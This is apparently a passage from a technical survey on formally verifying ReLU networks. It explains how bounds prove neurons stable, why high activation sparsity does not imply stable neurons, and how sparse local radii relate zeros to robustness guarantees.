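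The problem is easy to fix here because both copies of h are stably active. The verifier can replace them with x, and the two terms cancel. Xiao and colleagues improve interval arithmetic in this way. In their example, two stably active neurons compute x + 2 and −x + 2. Their sum is always 4, but plain interval arithmetic bounds it only between 3 and 5.

The substitution no longer works if the copies are themselves unstable. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the constant is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so z is always −0.4. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.6. The linear relaxation lets each copy of h lie anywhere between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, one copy can be 0.5 while the other is 0, which makes z equal to 0.1, so even the linear program fails to prove the neuron stable, though splitting on the sign of x would prove it.

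A verifier may treat some stable neurons as unstable, but any neuron it has proved stable is stable. Loose bounds therefore slow down an exact verifier but do not make its answer wrong.

Xiao and colleagues compared the average number of neurons that each method left unstable in an MNIST network with three hidden layers, at ε = 0.1:

| Method | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
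| Linear programs | 61.14 | 185.30 | 31.73 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 185.96 | 43.40 |
| Plain interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 188.44 | 69.96 |

The methods give the same counts for the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact, and nearly the same for the second. In the third layer, which has 100 neurons, plain interval arithmetic gives more than twice as many unstable neurons as the linear programs do. The linear-program counts are labeled "exact", but they can also include stable neurons, as the example with 0.4 shows. The difference between the methods was smaller for a network trained for ε = 0.3, where plain interval arithmetic gave 48.27 unstable neurons in the third layer and the linear programs gave 40.74.

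### Bounds for the right region

Pre-activation bounds are valid only within the region used to compute them. Bounds computed over all possible images are therefore valid in a small ball around one image, but much looser than necessary.

Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect by verifying the same classifier at ε = 0.1 several times, each time removing one feature of their method. In one test, they computed the bounds over all possible images and only then restricted the input to the ball. In another, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The results are averages per image.

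| Version | Time to compute bounds | Time to solve | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds from the full domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

All three versions encode the same question exactly, but solving took about 700 times as long with bounds from the full domain. One can compute most of these bounds once, in 3,593 seconds, and reuse them for every image, but this saves only about two seconds per image, far less than the extra solving time.

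The number of neurons that the verifier cannot prove stable also depends on the size of the ball, and rises as ε grows. Tjeng and colleagues found a sharp increase just beyond ε = 0.102 for this classifier, which its developers had trained to be robust at ε = 0.1.

### Branching fixes more neurons

A neuron that is stable over a region is stable over every part of it. An unstable neuron may become stable when the region shrinks. Splitting on a neuron leaves a smaller set of inputs in each subproblem, so it can also fix the phases of other neurons.

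In the example with ten neurons, suppose the solver first splits on neuron 5. If neuron 5 is inactive, x is at most 5/11, so neurons 6 to 10 must be inactive too. If it is active, neurons 1 to 4 must be active. This one split therefore fixes the phase of at least half the neurons in each subproblem.

To find neurons that are stable only in the current subproblem, a verifier has to recompute bounds during the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, an SMT-style verifier that does this. Among the neurons whose phases are still undecided, it selects those with a bound closest to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to fix their phases. It tightens the bound nearer zero first, then the other if the neuron is still unstable. The calculation takes into account the phases chosen so far.

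In a small worked example, quick bounds put one neuron's pre-activation value between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raised the lower bound to 0, which made the neuron stably active, so VeriStable never had to split on it.

VeriStable extends an earlier verifier, NeuralSAT, which solved only 4 of 51 difficult problems within 15 minutes each. Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many. VeriStable also searches several branches in parallel and restarts when a search is going badly, so stable neurons explain only part of this gain.

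Recomputing all the bounds after every split is often too slow. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, it can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing branch-and-bound verifiers therefore kept their initial bounds for hidden neurons. Clip-and-Verify, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, updates the bounds with less computation.

Each split implies a linear inequality that the input must satisfy. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Neither input can then exceed 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the box to [0, 0.5]². It already has linear functions that bound every neuron and only needs to evaluate them on the smaller box. For a neuron with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, the maximum of z falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so the neuron is now stably inactive. For the large network above, such an update takes 0.3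 seconds instead of 10.

Shrinking the box loses some information because the smaller box still contains points that violate the inequality, such as the corner (0.5, 0.5). For z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, the smaller box still gives a maximum of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a second version, complete clipping, which applies the inequality directly to selected neurons. This would lower the maximum to −0.3 and prove this neuron stable too.

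On a set of control problems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. In both cases the verifier split the input region rather than individual neurons. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, adding Clip-and-Verify to an existing verifier that splits neurons raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 126. These results don't show how many more neurons became stable, because tighter bounds also help with neurons that remain unstable.

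### Fewer than one binary variable per unstable neuron

Some unstable neurons do not need a binary variable. Xu and colleagues show that whether a neuron needs one depends on the sign of the weight through which it affects the quantity being optimized.

Suppose a solver minimizes 2y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of two unstable neurons. The inequalities y₁ ≥ z₁ and y₁ ≥ 0 are enough for y₁, because minimizing lowers it to max(0, z₁), the correct output. But minimizing also raises y₂, so without the other two inequalities and the binary variable, y₂ could exceed max(0, z₂).

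If the solver maximizes the same expression, y₁ needs a binary variable but y₂ doesn't. Finding both a lower and an upper bound for an output requires solving two problems, and a standard encoding uses one binary variable per unstable neuron in each. The new encoding needs that variable in only one of the two problems, which halves the total for the last hidden layer. A robustness question requires only the minimum of a difference between two scores, so the saving there depends on the signs of the weights and could be anything from none of the last hidden layer's binary variables to all of them.

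The saving does not extend to earlier layers. A neuron there affects the network's output through the constraints for later neurons, so minimization does not force the neuron's own output to the correct value. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, Xu and colleagues prove that each unstable neuron in these layers needs its own binary variable. This result can hold only for a general encoding, since particular networks may need fewer variables. The ten neurons in the earlier example have only 11 patterns, so four binary variables are enough to number them.

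Their verifier, LayerABS, still uses the idea in every layer. When it bounds a neuron in the fourth layer, the third layer is the last hidden layer of that smaller problem, so the saving applies there. The resulting bounds may then prove later neurons stable.

On ten small networks, the largest with nine layers of 200 neurons, the new encoding alone reduced the average time by 10% to 34%, counting only images that did not time out. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, LayerABS timed out on 17 of 100 images with either the new or the standard encoding, compared with 34 for the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. That improvement therefore comes from the layer-by-layer procedure, not from the smaller number of binary variables.

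### Gated layers, softmax and normalization

In a plain ReLU network, stably active and stably inactive neurons are equally good at removing binary variables. In the gated blocks of many language models, a stably inactive gate simplifies verification much more than a stably active one. The inactive gate makes the neuron's output 0 over the whole region, whereas the active gate leaves a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic in the input. The ReLU no longer needs a binary variable, but a linear program cannot represent the product exactly.

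For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the gate's pre-activation is x + 2 and the other factor is x − 1. The gate is stably active, and the neuron outputs x² + x − 2. The standard linear bounds for a product, using only the factors' ranges of [2, 3] and [−1, 0], place the output between −1.5 and −1 at x = 0.5, where the true value is −1.25. Splitting the interval for x would narrow the gap, but no finite number of splits would close it everywhere. With many inputs, minimizing a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, even when every phase is fixed.

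Applying ReLU to both factors, as the TurboSparse models do, gives the verifier a second way to prove that the output is zero. When both factors are stably active, the quadratic term remains.

Even if every ReLU in a language model were stable over a region, the model would not be linear there, because its normalization and attention layers are also nonlinear. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues requires every layer to be piecewise linear. Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, meets this requirement because it uses fixed constants after training, but the normalization layers in language models divide each vector by a measure of its size, which changes with the input. Attention layers turn scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights with the softmax function, exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)), and multiply these weights by vectors that also depend on the input.

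Verifiers can still prove properties of these models by bounding the nonlinear parts. Shi and colleagues' method for smooth activations also accepts other nonlinear operations, and they applied it to a power-flow problem for electrical grids. On a benchmark of vision transformers, which use softmax, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of verified instances from 59% to 61% and halved the average time for those instances. They list an upper limit of 100% for that benchmark, so the property may also hold for the remaining 39%.

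## Why many zeros on every input do not make neurons stable

A verifier saves a binary variable for each neuron that it proves inactive over a region. In the OPT language models, about 95% of the neurons in a feed-forward block output zero on an average token. Putting these two facts together suggests the following argument:

1. On typical inputs, 95% of the neurons output zero.
2. So 95% of the neurons output zero on every input in the region.
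3. So the same 95% of the neurons output zero throughout the region.
4. So a verifier can drop the binary variables of those neurons.

The argument starts from a measurement by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of activations in every layer were zero on Wikipedia text. But each later step can fail even when the step before it is true.

### From typical inputs to every input

The number of active neurons on a single input can be far from the average. When Cetin and colleagues trained a model with their strongest penalty on activations, fewer than one of the 5,632 neurons in a layer was active on average, a sparsity above 99.98%. However, a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred neurons.

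A reported minimum can also be an average. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean sparsity of 92.73% for Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The reported minimum, 91.76%, is the lowest of 256 batch means. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a single token with no zeros would lower the mean by less than 0.1 percentage points. Batch means suit the paper's goal of storing activations in less memory during training, but verification depends on the worst input.

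The worst input in a region may also be one that nobody would ever sample. Suppose a neuron in the first layer reads the 784 pixels of an image, its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and its pre-activation at the central image is −2. The region is the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around that image. To raise the pre-activation as much as possible, one brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. The changes add up to

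784 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 3.92.

The pre-activation is therefore −2 at the center of the ball and ranges from −5.92 to 1.92 over the whole ball. The neuron outputs zero at the center but is active at one corner, so it is unstable. A different bounding method would not change this, because interval bounds are already exact in the first layer.

Random testing would almost certainly miss this. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and each pixel shifts by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, most of the shifts cancel out, and the pre-activation stays near −2 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to be from its mean, gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁴ that the pre-activation is positive. The neuron outputs zero on practically the whole ball but still needs a binary variable.

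The calculation assumes that the central image has pixel values between 0.1 and 0.9, so that every pixel can get brighter or darker. Many MNIST pixels are black and can only get brighter. If the whole image were black and half of the total weight were positive, the pre-activation could rise by only 1.96, to −0.04, and the same neuron would be stably inactive.

One neuron becoming active hardly changes a layer's sparsity, but many neurons can become active together. For example, a layer might have 100 neurons, each with weights of ±0.05 and a pre-activation of −2 at the center of the ball, and the signs of each neuron's weights might match one common pattern on about 80% of the pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of that pattern raises each pre-activation by about 3.92 · (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 2.35. All 100 neurons become active, so the layer's sparsity falls from 100% to 0% within the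 ball.

### The same neurons or different neurons

Some layers do have many zeros on every input in a region. It still doesn't follow that the zeros belong to the same neurons each time. Compare two statements:

- For every input x in the region, there is a set of 95% of the neurons that all output zero on x.
- There is a set of 95% of the neurons that all output zero on every input x in the region.

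The set can change with x in the first statement, but the second requires one set that works for all inputs. Inferring the second from the first is a mistake called a quantifier shift. For example, suppose a museum has 20 guards and only one works each night. Then 95% of the guards are at home on any given night, but if all 20 take turns, none of them is always at home.

A layer of 20 neurons with two inputs can behave like the museum. Neuron i has the weight vector

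w_i = (cos(18° · i), sin(18° · i)), for i = 0, 1, …, 19.

These vectors have length 1 and point in 20 directions, 18° apart. The pre-activation of neuron i is

z_i(x) = w_i · x − cos 18°,

where w_i · x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs, and cos 18° is about 0.951. Let the region be the regular polygon whose 20 corners are the points w_i.

At the center of the polygon, x is (0, 0) and every pre-activation is −0.951, so all 20 neurons output zero. At the corner w_j, the pre-activation of neuron i is the cosine of the angle between w_i and w_j, minus 0.951. This is 1 − 0.951 = 0.049 for neuron j, exactly 0 for its two neighbors, and negative for the other 17, so only neuron j is active. Each neuron is therefore active at its own corner and inactive at the center, so none of the 20 is stable.

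Yet no input in the polygon activates more than two neurons. Suppose neurons i and j are both active at x. Adding their two conditions gives

(w_i + w_j) · x > 2 cos 18°.

If i and j are not neighbors, their weight vectors are at least 36° apart, and w_i + w_j has length at most 2 cos 18°. Every point in the polygon is within 1 of the center, so the left side can't exceed 2 cos 18°. Two active neurons must therefore be neighbors, and three neurons can't all be neighbors of one another.

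| Input | Active neurons | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Center of the polygon | none | 100% |
| Corner w_j | j | 95% |
| Midpoint between corners w_j and w_(j+1) | j and j+1 | 90% |

At least 90% of the neurons output zero on every input, but no neuron is stable. Using 40 neurons 9° apart and replacing cos 18° with cos 9° raises this minimum to 95%. With n neurons, the sparsity is at least 1 − 2/n, so guaranteeing any sparsity below 100% does not ensure that even one neuron is stable.

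The average sparsity over the polygon is even higher, at 99.5%, because neuron i is active only in the triangle with corners w_(i−1), w_i and w_(i+1), which covers about 0.49% of the area. Averaging over inputs first or over neurons first gives the same number, so an average sparsity of 99.5% means that the average neuron is inactive on 99.5% of the inputs. In this example, every neuron is inactive on that same fraction.

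A polygon is an unusual region, but the same thing can happen in the usual ball around an image. Start with an evenly gray image and give each neuron weights of ±0.05 on the 784 pixels and a pre-activation of −2 at the center, as before. Now choose the signs so that any two neurons agree on exactly half of the pixels. Where two neurons disagree, moving a pixel raises one pre-activation and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum does not change. The 392 pixels where they agree can raise the sum by at most

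2 · 392 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 3.92.

The sum starts at −4 and never gets above −0.08, so the two neurons can't both be active. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Such matrices provide enough sign patterns for 784 of these neurons. In a layer built from them, at most one neuron is active on any image in the ball, so the sparsity is at least 99.87%. But each neuron can reach 1.92 on its own, so all 784 are unstable.

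These layers are artificial, but the sets of zeros in trained models do change with the input. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, point out that sparse activations could in principle come from a few neurons that are always active and many that never are. In the language model T5, however, they found that every neuron in the first feed-forward layer was active on at least one of 409,600 token positions. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a small model in which 3.0% of the last layer's neurons were active on an average token, but 95.6% were active on at least one token in a batch of 8,192.

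### From permanent zeros to fewer binary variables

Even if a neuron outputs zero on every input in the region, a verifier can remove its binary variable only after proving this, and it may be unable to. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) shows that checking whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard. The paper starts from the known result that checking whether a network's output is at least 0 is NP-complete. If we attach another ReLU to the output, the output becomes the new neuron's pre-activation, so checking that neuron's stability means answering the same kind of question about the output. Verifiers therefore rely on bounds, which can be too loose to prove that a neuron always outputs zero in the region, as with the neuron that subtracted one copy of a value from the other.

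A verifier cannot replace the proof with a large sample of inputs. In the polygon example, each neuron is inactive on 99.51% of the area. After 100 random points, about 12 of the 20 neurons would have output only zeros, and all 12 would be unstable.

Dropping such a neuron's binary variable without proving that its output is zero on the whole ball can make an exact verifier produce a false proof, which a loose bound cannot do. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct class exceeds its score for another class by 1 − h, where h is the output of the neuron with 784 inputs. A verifier that fixed h at 0 would find a difference of 1 on the whole ball and report that the classifier is robust. At the worst corner, h is 1.92 and the difference is −0.92, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

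A sample can rule out stability. Serra and colleagues first run the training images through the network and record which phases each neuron has shown. A neuron that has shown both phases is unstable and needs no further checking. A mixed-integer solver then searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a phase they have not yet shown. The search repeats until the solver proves that no input can put any neuron into a new phase. Every neuron that has shown only one phase by then is stable.

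In the polygon example, if a run starts from the center, all 20 neurons are inactive on the first input. The best next input, such as the midpoint between two corners, activates two neighboring neurons. Ten such inputs are enough to show that all 20 neurons are unstable. For a network with N neurons, the method solves at most N + 1 optimization problems. Checking the training images first made the method faster by a median factor of 3.2 on MNIST networks.

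Another option is to change the network. Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with the constant 0 if it is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it is inactive on fewer than 10%. This rule, which they call a heuristic, lowered the test accuracy of one MNIST network only from 98.99% to 98.94%. The verifier then examines the modified network, where the replaced neurons need no binary variables. Its proof is valid for that network, but the original may behave differently on some image in the region.

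### What the number of zeros does imply

The sparsity S(x) does limit how many neurons can be stable. We write min S and max S for the smallest and largest values of S(x) over the region.

A stably inactive neuron outputs zero on every input, so it is one of the zeros counted in S(x), whichever x one chooses. This gives

share of stably inactive neurons ≤ min S.

A stably active neuron is not one of the zeros, so it belongs to the remaining 1 − S(x) of the neurons on every input. This gives

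share of stably active neurons ≤ 1 − max S.

All other neurons are unstable. Subtracting both limits from 1 gives

share of unstable neurons ≥ 1 − min S − (1 − max S) = max S − min S.

The limit on stably active neurons can fail at inputs where a pre-activation is exactly 0, because a stably active neuron can output zero there. In the three-neuron network from the beginning, all three neurons output zero at (0, 0), although B is stably active over the square [0,1]². The computation of max S should therefore exclude inputs where any pre-activation is exactly 0.

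The inequality holds with equality for that network. All three neurons are active at (1, 0), so S is 0 there, and two of the three output zero at (0.2, 0.5), so S is 2/3 there. At least two thirds of the neurons must therefore be unstable over the square, and exactly two, A and C, are.

The inequality is very weak for the polygon. The sparsity varies between 90% and 100%, so at least 10% of the neurons must be unstable, but all of them are. For the 784 neurons with Hadamard signs, it guarantees only that at least 0.13% are unstable, and again all of them are. The bound can even be zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons have the pre-activations x and −x. If we exclude x = 0, exactly one of them is active on each input, so S is always 50% and max S − min S is 0, although both neurons are unstable.

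The inequality is weak because it uses only the number of zeros, which stays the same when one neuron becomes active and another becomes inactive. Comparing the activation patterns recovers some of the lost information, because any neuron with different phases at two inputs is unstable. For example, opposite corners of the polygon both have 95% sparsity, so comparing their counts doesn't show that any neuron is unstable. But their patterns differ in two neurons, so at least 10% of the neurons are unstable.

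Any two inputs in the region give a valid lower limit on the number of unstable neurons, so one can apply the inequality to a sample without knowing the true minimum and maximum. Suppose a layer of 5,632 neurons has a mean of 30 active neurons per token and a maximum of 300, roughly the spread that Cetin and colleagues found in their sparse models. Then some token activates at most 30 neurons and another activates 300, so at least 270 neurons, or about 5%, are unstable over any region that contains both tokens' layer inputs.

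If the average sparsity over a region is 95%, then min S is at most 95%, so at most 95% of the neurons can be stably inactive. The measured sparsity is therefore an upper bound on the fraction of stably inactive neurons, but the original argument uses it as a lower bound.

### Stable neurons without zeros

A layer can also have only stable neurons and no zeros. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and all weights and biases in the network are positive. Each neuron in the first layer then has a pre-activation of at least its bias, so it is always active and its output is positive. The next layer therefore receives only positive inputs, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every later layer. Every neuron is stably active over [0,1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. Sparsity is 0% throughout this region, so there are no zeros that would let an engineer skip computation. The verifier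 still needs no binary variables, because it can treat the whole network as one linear function there.

Such a network could not do much, but a milder case appears in a worked example by Zhong and colleagues. Their network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer of five ReLU neurons. Bounds prove that one neuron is always inactive and three are always active. If h is the output of the fifth neuron, the first output of the network simplifies to

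y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − h.

Four of the five neurons (80%) are stable, but except on inputs where a pre-activation is exactly 0, the sparsity is only 20% when the fifth neuron is active and 40% when it is inactive. Most of the simplification therefore comes from neurons that output no zeros.

More generally, one can reverse the signs of all the weights and the bias of any neuron in a single layer. Its pre-activation changes from z to −z, so the neuron becomes active where it was inactive and inactive where it was active. If it kept one phase over the region before, it still does, and if it was unstable, it still is. Doing this to every neuron in the layer changes a sparsity of S into 1 − S, again leaving out pre-activations of exactly 0, but the number of stable neurons stays the same. All four combinations of high or low sparsity and stable or unstable neurons are therefore possible:

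| Layer and region | Sparsity | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons on the polygon | 90% to 100% | 0% |
| The same layer with reversed signs | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| Positive weights and biases on [0,1]^d | 0% | 100% |
| The same layer with reversed signs | 100% | 100% |

The reversed layers compute different functions, so this is not a way to make a trained model sparser.

### Very small regions

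The polygon may be far too large to be representative, because verification usually concerns a small neighborhood of one input, where the activation pattern has little room to change. To see how much a smaller region helps, we can keep the 20 neurons and replace the polygon with a square in which each of the two inputs can move by only ε = 0.001.

If the first square is centered at (0, 0), every pre-activation is −0.951 there and changes by less than 0.0015 within the square. All 20 neurons are therefore stably inactive, so the chain of reasoning gives the right answer here.

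If the square is instead centered at (0.951, 0), all 20 neurons still output zero at its center, so the two centers have the same sparsity. But neuron 0 has the weight vector (1, 0), and its pre-activation is x₁ − cos 18°. As x₁ goes from 0.950 to 0.952, the pre-activation rises from about −0.00106 to 0.00094, so neuron 0 is unstable. The other 19 neurons are stably inactive.

The objection is therefore partly right, because shrinking the region from the polygon to either tiny square makes at least 19 of the 20 neurons stable, and an even smaller square around (0.951, 0) would make the last one stable as well. But the number of zeros at the center is the same for both squares, even though only the second has an unstable neuron. If the signs of the neurons were reversed, all 20 would be active at both centers, and the first square would still have no unstable neurons and the second would still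 have one.

Squares like the second are uncommon in this example. With centers chosen at random in the polygon, about 1% of squares contain a phase boundary, so a given neuron is unstable in about 0.05% of all squares. A larger network has more boundaries, and at the same rate per neuron, a network with 100,000 neurons would have about 50 unstable ones in an average region.

A small ε also does not guarantee a small change in the pre-activation. The 784 neurons with Hadamard signs were all unstable in a ball of radius 0.1, a standard size for MNIST, because each neuron adds up 784 small changes. With a radius of 0.05, each pre-activation would stay within −2 ± 1.96, and all 784 neurons would be stably inactive. The sparsity at the central image is 100% in both cases, but the largest possible change exceeds the margin of 2 only at the larger radius.

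## When zeros do carry over to a region

For a neuron in the first layer, a zero at the center of a ball carries over to the whole ball if and only if the largest change in pre-activation that the ball allows is no larger than the margin.

### The margin condition

Let z(x) = w·x + b be the neuron's pre-activation. If the input moves from x to x + δ, the pre-activation becomes

z(x + δ) = z(x) + w·δ.

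In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, w·δ is largest when each entry of δ is ε or −ε, with the same sign as its weight. This gives ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, so the neuron outputs zero on the whole ball exactly when

w·x + b ≤ −ε‖w‖₁.

An ℓ2 ball limits the ordinary length of δ to ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the length of w times the length of δ, and it reaches this value when δ points in the same direction as w. With ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), the condition is

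w·x + b ≤ −ε‖w‖₂.

A neuron with w = (3, −4) and b = −0.1 has pre-activation 1.5 − 2 − 0.1 = −0.6 at the input (0.5, 0.5). In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.1 around this input, the pre-activation can rise by 0.1 · 7 = 0.7, reaching 0.1 at the corner (0.6, 0.4), so the neuron is unstable. In the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, it can rise by only 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, to −0.1, so the neuron is stably inactive.

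The radius at which the neuron can first change phase is the margin divided by the norm, here 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 for the ℓ∞ ball and 0.6/5 = 0.12 for the ℓ2 ball. The two radii can differ greatly when there are many inputs. The neuron with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a pre-activation of −2 can change phase at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.051, where every pixel can move by that amount, but it stays inactive up to an ℓ2 radius of 1.43.

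A neuron is stably active when w·x + b ≥ ε‖w‖₁, by the same argument with the signs reversed. These tests are exact only for a full ball, not one cut off at the limits of the pixel range.

### The sparse local radius

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extend the ℓ2 test from one neuron to a layer. They divide each pre-activation by the length of the neuron's weight vector, qᵢ = zᵢ/‖wᵢ‖₂, and define the sparse local radius for s neurons as

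r(s) = max(0, the s-th largest of −q₁, …, −qₙ).

By their lemma, if at least s neurons are inactive to begin with, the s neurons with the most negative qᵢ stay inactive under every change to the layer's input of length at most r(s). This holds because each of these neurons has a pre-activation of at most −‖wᵢ‖₂ · r(s) and the change can add at most ‖wᵢ‖₂ · r(s), so the result is at most 0. For other kinds of ball, only the norm that divides zᵢ changes, and for the ℓ∞ ball it is ‖wᵢ‖₁.

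The radius shrinks as s grows. Suppose six neurons have qᵢ values of −2, −1.1, −0.6, −0.25, −0.01 and 0.8, so five output zero. Keeping all five zeros allows a change of only 0.01, but giving up one allows a change of 0.25, and giving up two allows 0.6. Muthukumar and Sulam leave s adjustable for this reason. If the whole activation pattern must stay fixed, a single neuron close to zero can make the permitted change arbitrarily small.

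Verification uses the same relation to find the number of zeros for a given ball. In the first layer, the number of stably inactive neurons over a ball of radius ε is the largest s for which r(s) ≥ ε. For the 20 neurons on the polygon, r(20) at the center is 0.951, so all of them stay inactive in a disc that covers 92% of the polygon. The radius does not account for stably active neurons, which would also be useful to count in verification.

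### Several layers

When the network's input changes, the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, can change by more. ReLU cannot enlarge the change, since two numbers are never further apart after ReLU than before. The weight matrix can enlarge it by at most the matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector.

Zeros that persist make this factor smaller. If a neuron outputs zero both before and after the change, its row in the weight matrix contributes nothing to the change, and neither does its column in the next matrix. One can delete both and use the operator norm of what remains. If Lₖ is this reduced norm for layer k and rₖ is the radius for the zeros that one wants to keep there, all of them survive any input change up to

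the smallest of r₁, r₂/L₁, r₃/(L₁L₂), and so on.

For example, let the radii in three layers be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and let L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 3. The first layer tolerates an input change of 0.4, the second 0.3/2 = 0.15 and the third 0.3/6 = 0.05. The third layer's radius is close to the first layer's, but it tolerates an input change only one eighth as large.

Keeping more zeros in a layer lowers Lₖ, which helps the layers after it, but also lowers rₖ. Muthukumar and Sulam handle this trade-off with a greedy procedure. For a given ε, it keeps as many zeros as possible in the first layer, calculates how large a change can reach the second layer, keeps as many zeros as possible there, and continues. They prove that under these bounds no other choice keeps more zeros in any layer.

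After the first layer, the condition is sufficient for stability but no longer necessary. Some stable neurons don't meet it, because the input change that the first matrix lengthens most is usually not the one that brings a particular later neuron closest to zero.

### Robustness and generalization bounds

Within the radius, removing the neurons that stay inactive does not change the function the network computes. The smaller network may still be nonlinear, because its remaining neurons can switch between active and inactive.

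Muthukumar and Sulam wanted the smaller network because it gives a tighter limit on how fast the outputs can change than the full weight matrices do, which lets them guarantee a classifier's answer over a larger ball. Their limit was typically two to three times lower. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers, at most half the neurons in each layer were active on any image they tested, and larger perturbations made more neurons change phase.

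They also compared their guarantee with two other incomplete methods, FastLip and RecurJac, on networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. For ordinarily trained networks, RecurJac guaranteed the most images, and the new method was comparable to FastLip. When training also pushed each layer's weight vectors toward right angles with one another, the new method did best on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The new method was also much faster.

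In *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023), they apply the idea to generalization, the question of how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Some bounds on this gap depend on how far the outputs move when one perturbs the weights. The 2023 version of the radius therefore allows for changes in both. It divides each pre-activation by an upper limit on the size of the weight vectors times one on the size of the input. If the input changes by a fraction ε₀ of its limit and the weights by a fraction ε₁ of theirs, the chosen zeros survive when the radius is at least

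(1 + ε₀)(1 + ε₁) − 1.

If only the weights change, by 1% in every layer, the required radius is 0.01 in the first layer, 0.0201 in the second and 0.0303 in the third.

On MNIST, the resulting bounds were informative only in some settings. For a network with 100 hidden neurons, the bound fell below 100% error when centered on a model trained on 5% of the data. Deleting the neurons that stay at zero also removes the weights attached to them. If 80% of the neurons in two successive layers stay at zero, only 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% of the weights between those layers remain. Wider networks kept a smaller fraction of their weights, so more of their sparsity was stable. This is encouraging for verification, but the result is for weight changes of about one part in 10,000 and is little evidence about what happens when every pixel of an image can change by 0.1.

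### Pre-activations near the cutoff

For a first-layer neuron and an ℓ∞ ball, a neuron is unstable exactly when its pre-activation lies strictly between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁. Activation sparsity counts all pre-activations below zero, whereas the number of unstable neurons depends only on how many lie in a band around zero, on either side. If the neurons have similar weight norms, so that the region can change each pre-activation by up to t, and p is the density of pre-activations across the layer, then for small t

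share of unstable neurons ≈ 2t · p(0).

Shifting a ReLU moves both the cutoff and the band, because ReLU(x − b) switches from inactive to active at x = b. Suppose a layer's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and t = 0.1.

| Cutoff b | Zeros at the center of the ball | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 4.8% |
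| 3 | 97.7% | 1.1% |

Moving the cutoff from 0 to 1 triples the number of zeros but also makes more neurons unstable, because the new cutoff is at the peak of the distribution. Cutoffs of 0 and 2 give the same number of unstable neurons, although the layer has five times as many zeros with a cutoff of 2. The share of unstable neurons can also change while the share of zeros stays the same. If every pre-activation were half as far from the cutoff b = 3, the share of zeros would still be 97.7%, but 2.2% of the neurons would be unstable.

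A shift never makes a stably inactive neuron unstable, because it only lowers pre-activations relative to the cutoff. Every neuron that becomes unstable was active at the center before the shift. With b = 1, a neuron at −0.05 moves to −1.05 and becomes stable, while one at 1.05 moves to 0.05 and becomes unstable.

For the converted Llama 7B, the shift probably helps on both counts. Plain ReLU gave it 62% zeros. About 95% of the pre-activations lie below 1, the cutoff Mirzadeh and colleagues chose, so about a third lie between 0 and 1. If the density falls steadily from 0 upward, fewer pre-activations lie near 1 than near 0, and a small change in the block's input could switch fewer gates after the shift. In a model with most of its pre-activations well above zero, the same shift could have the opposite effect.

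### A limit on how many neurons are active together

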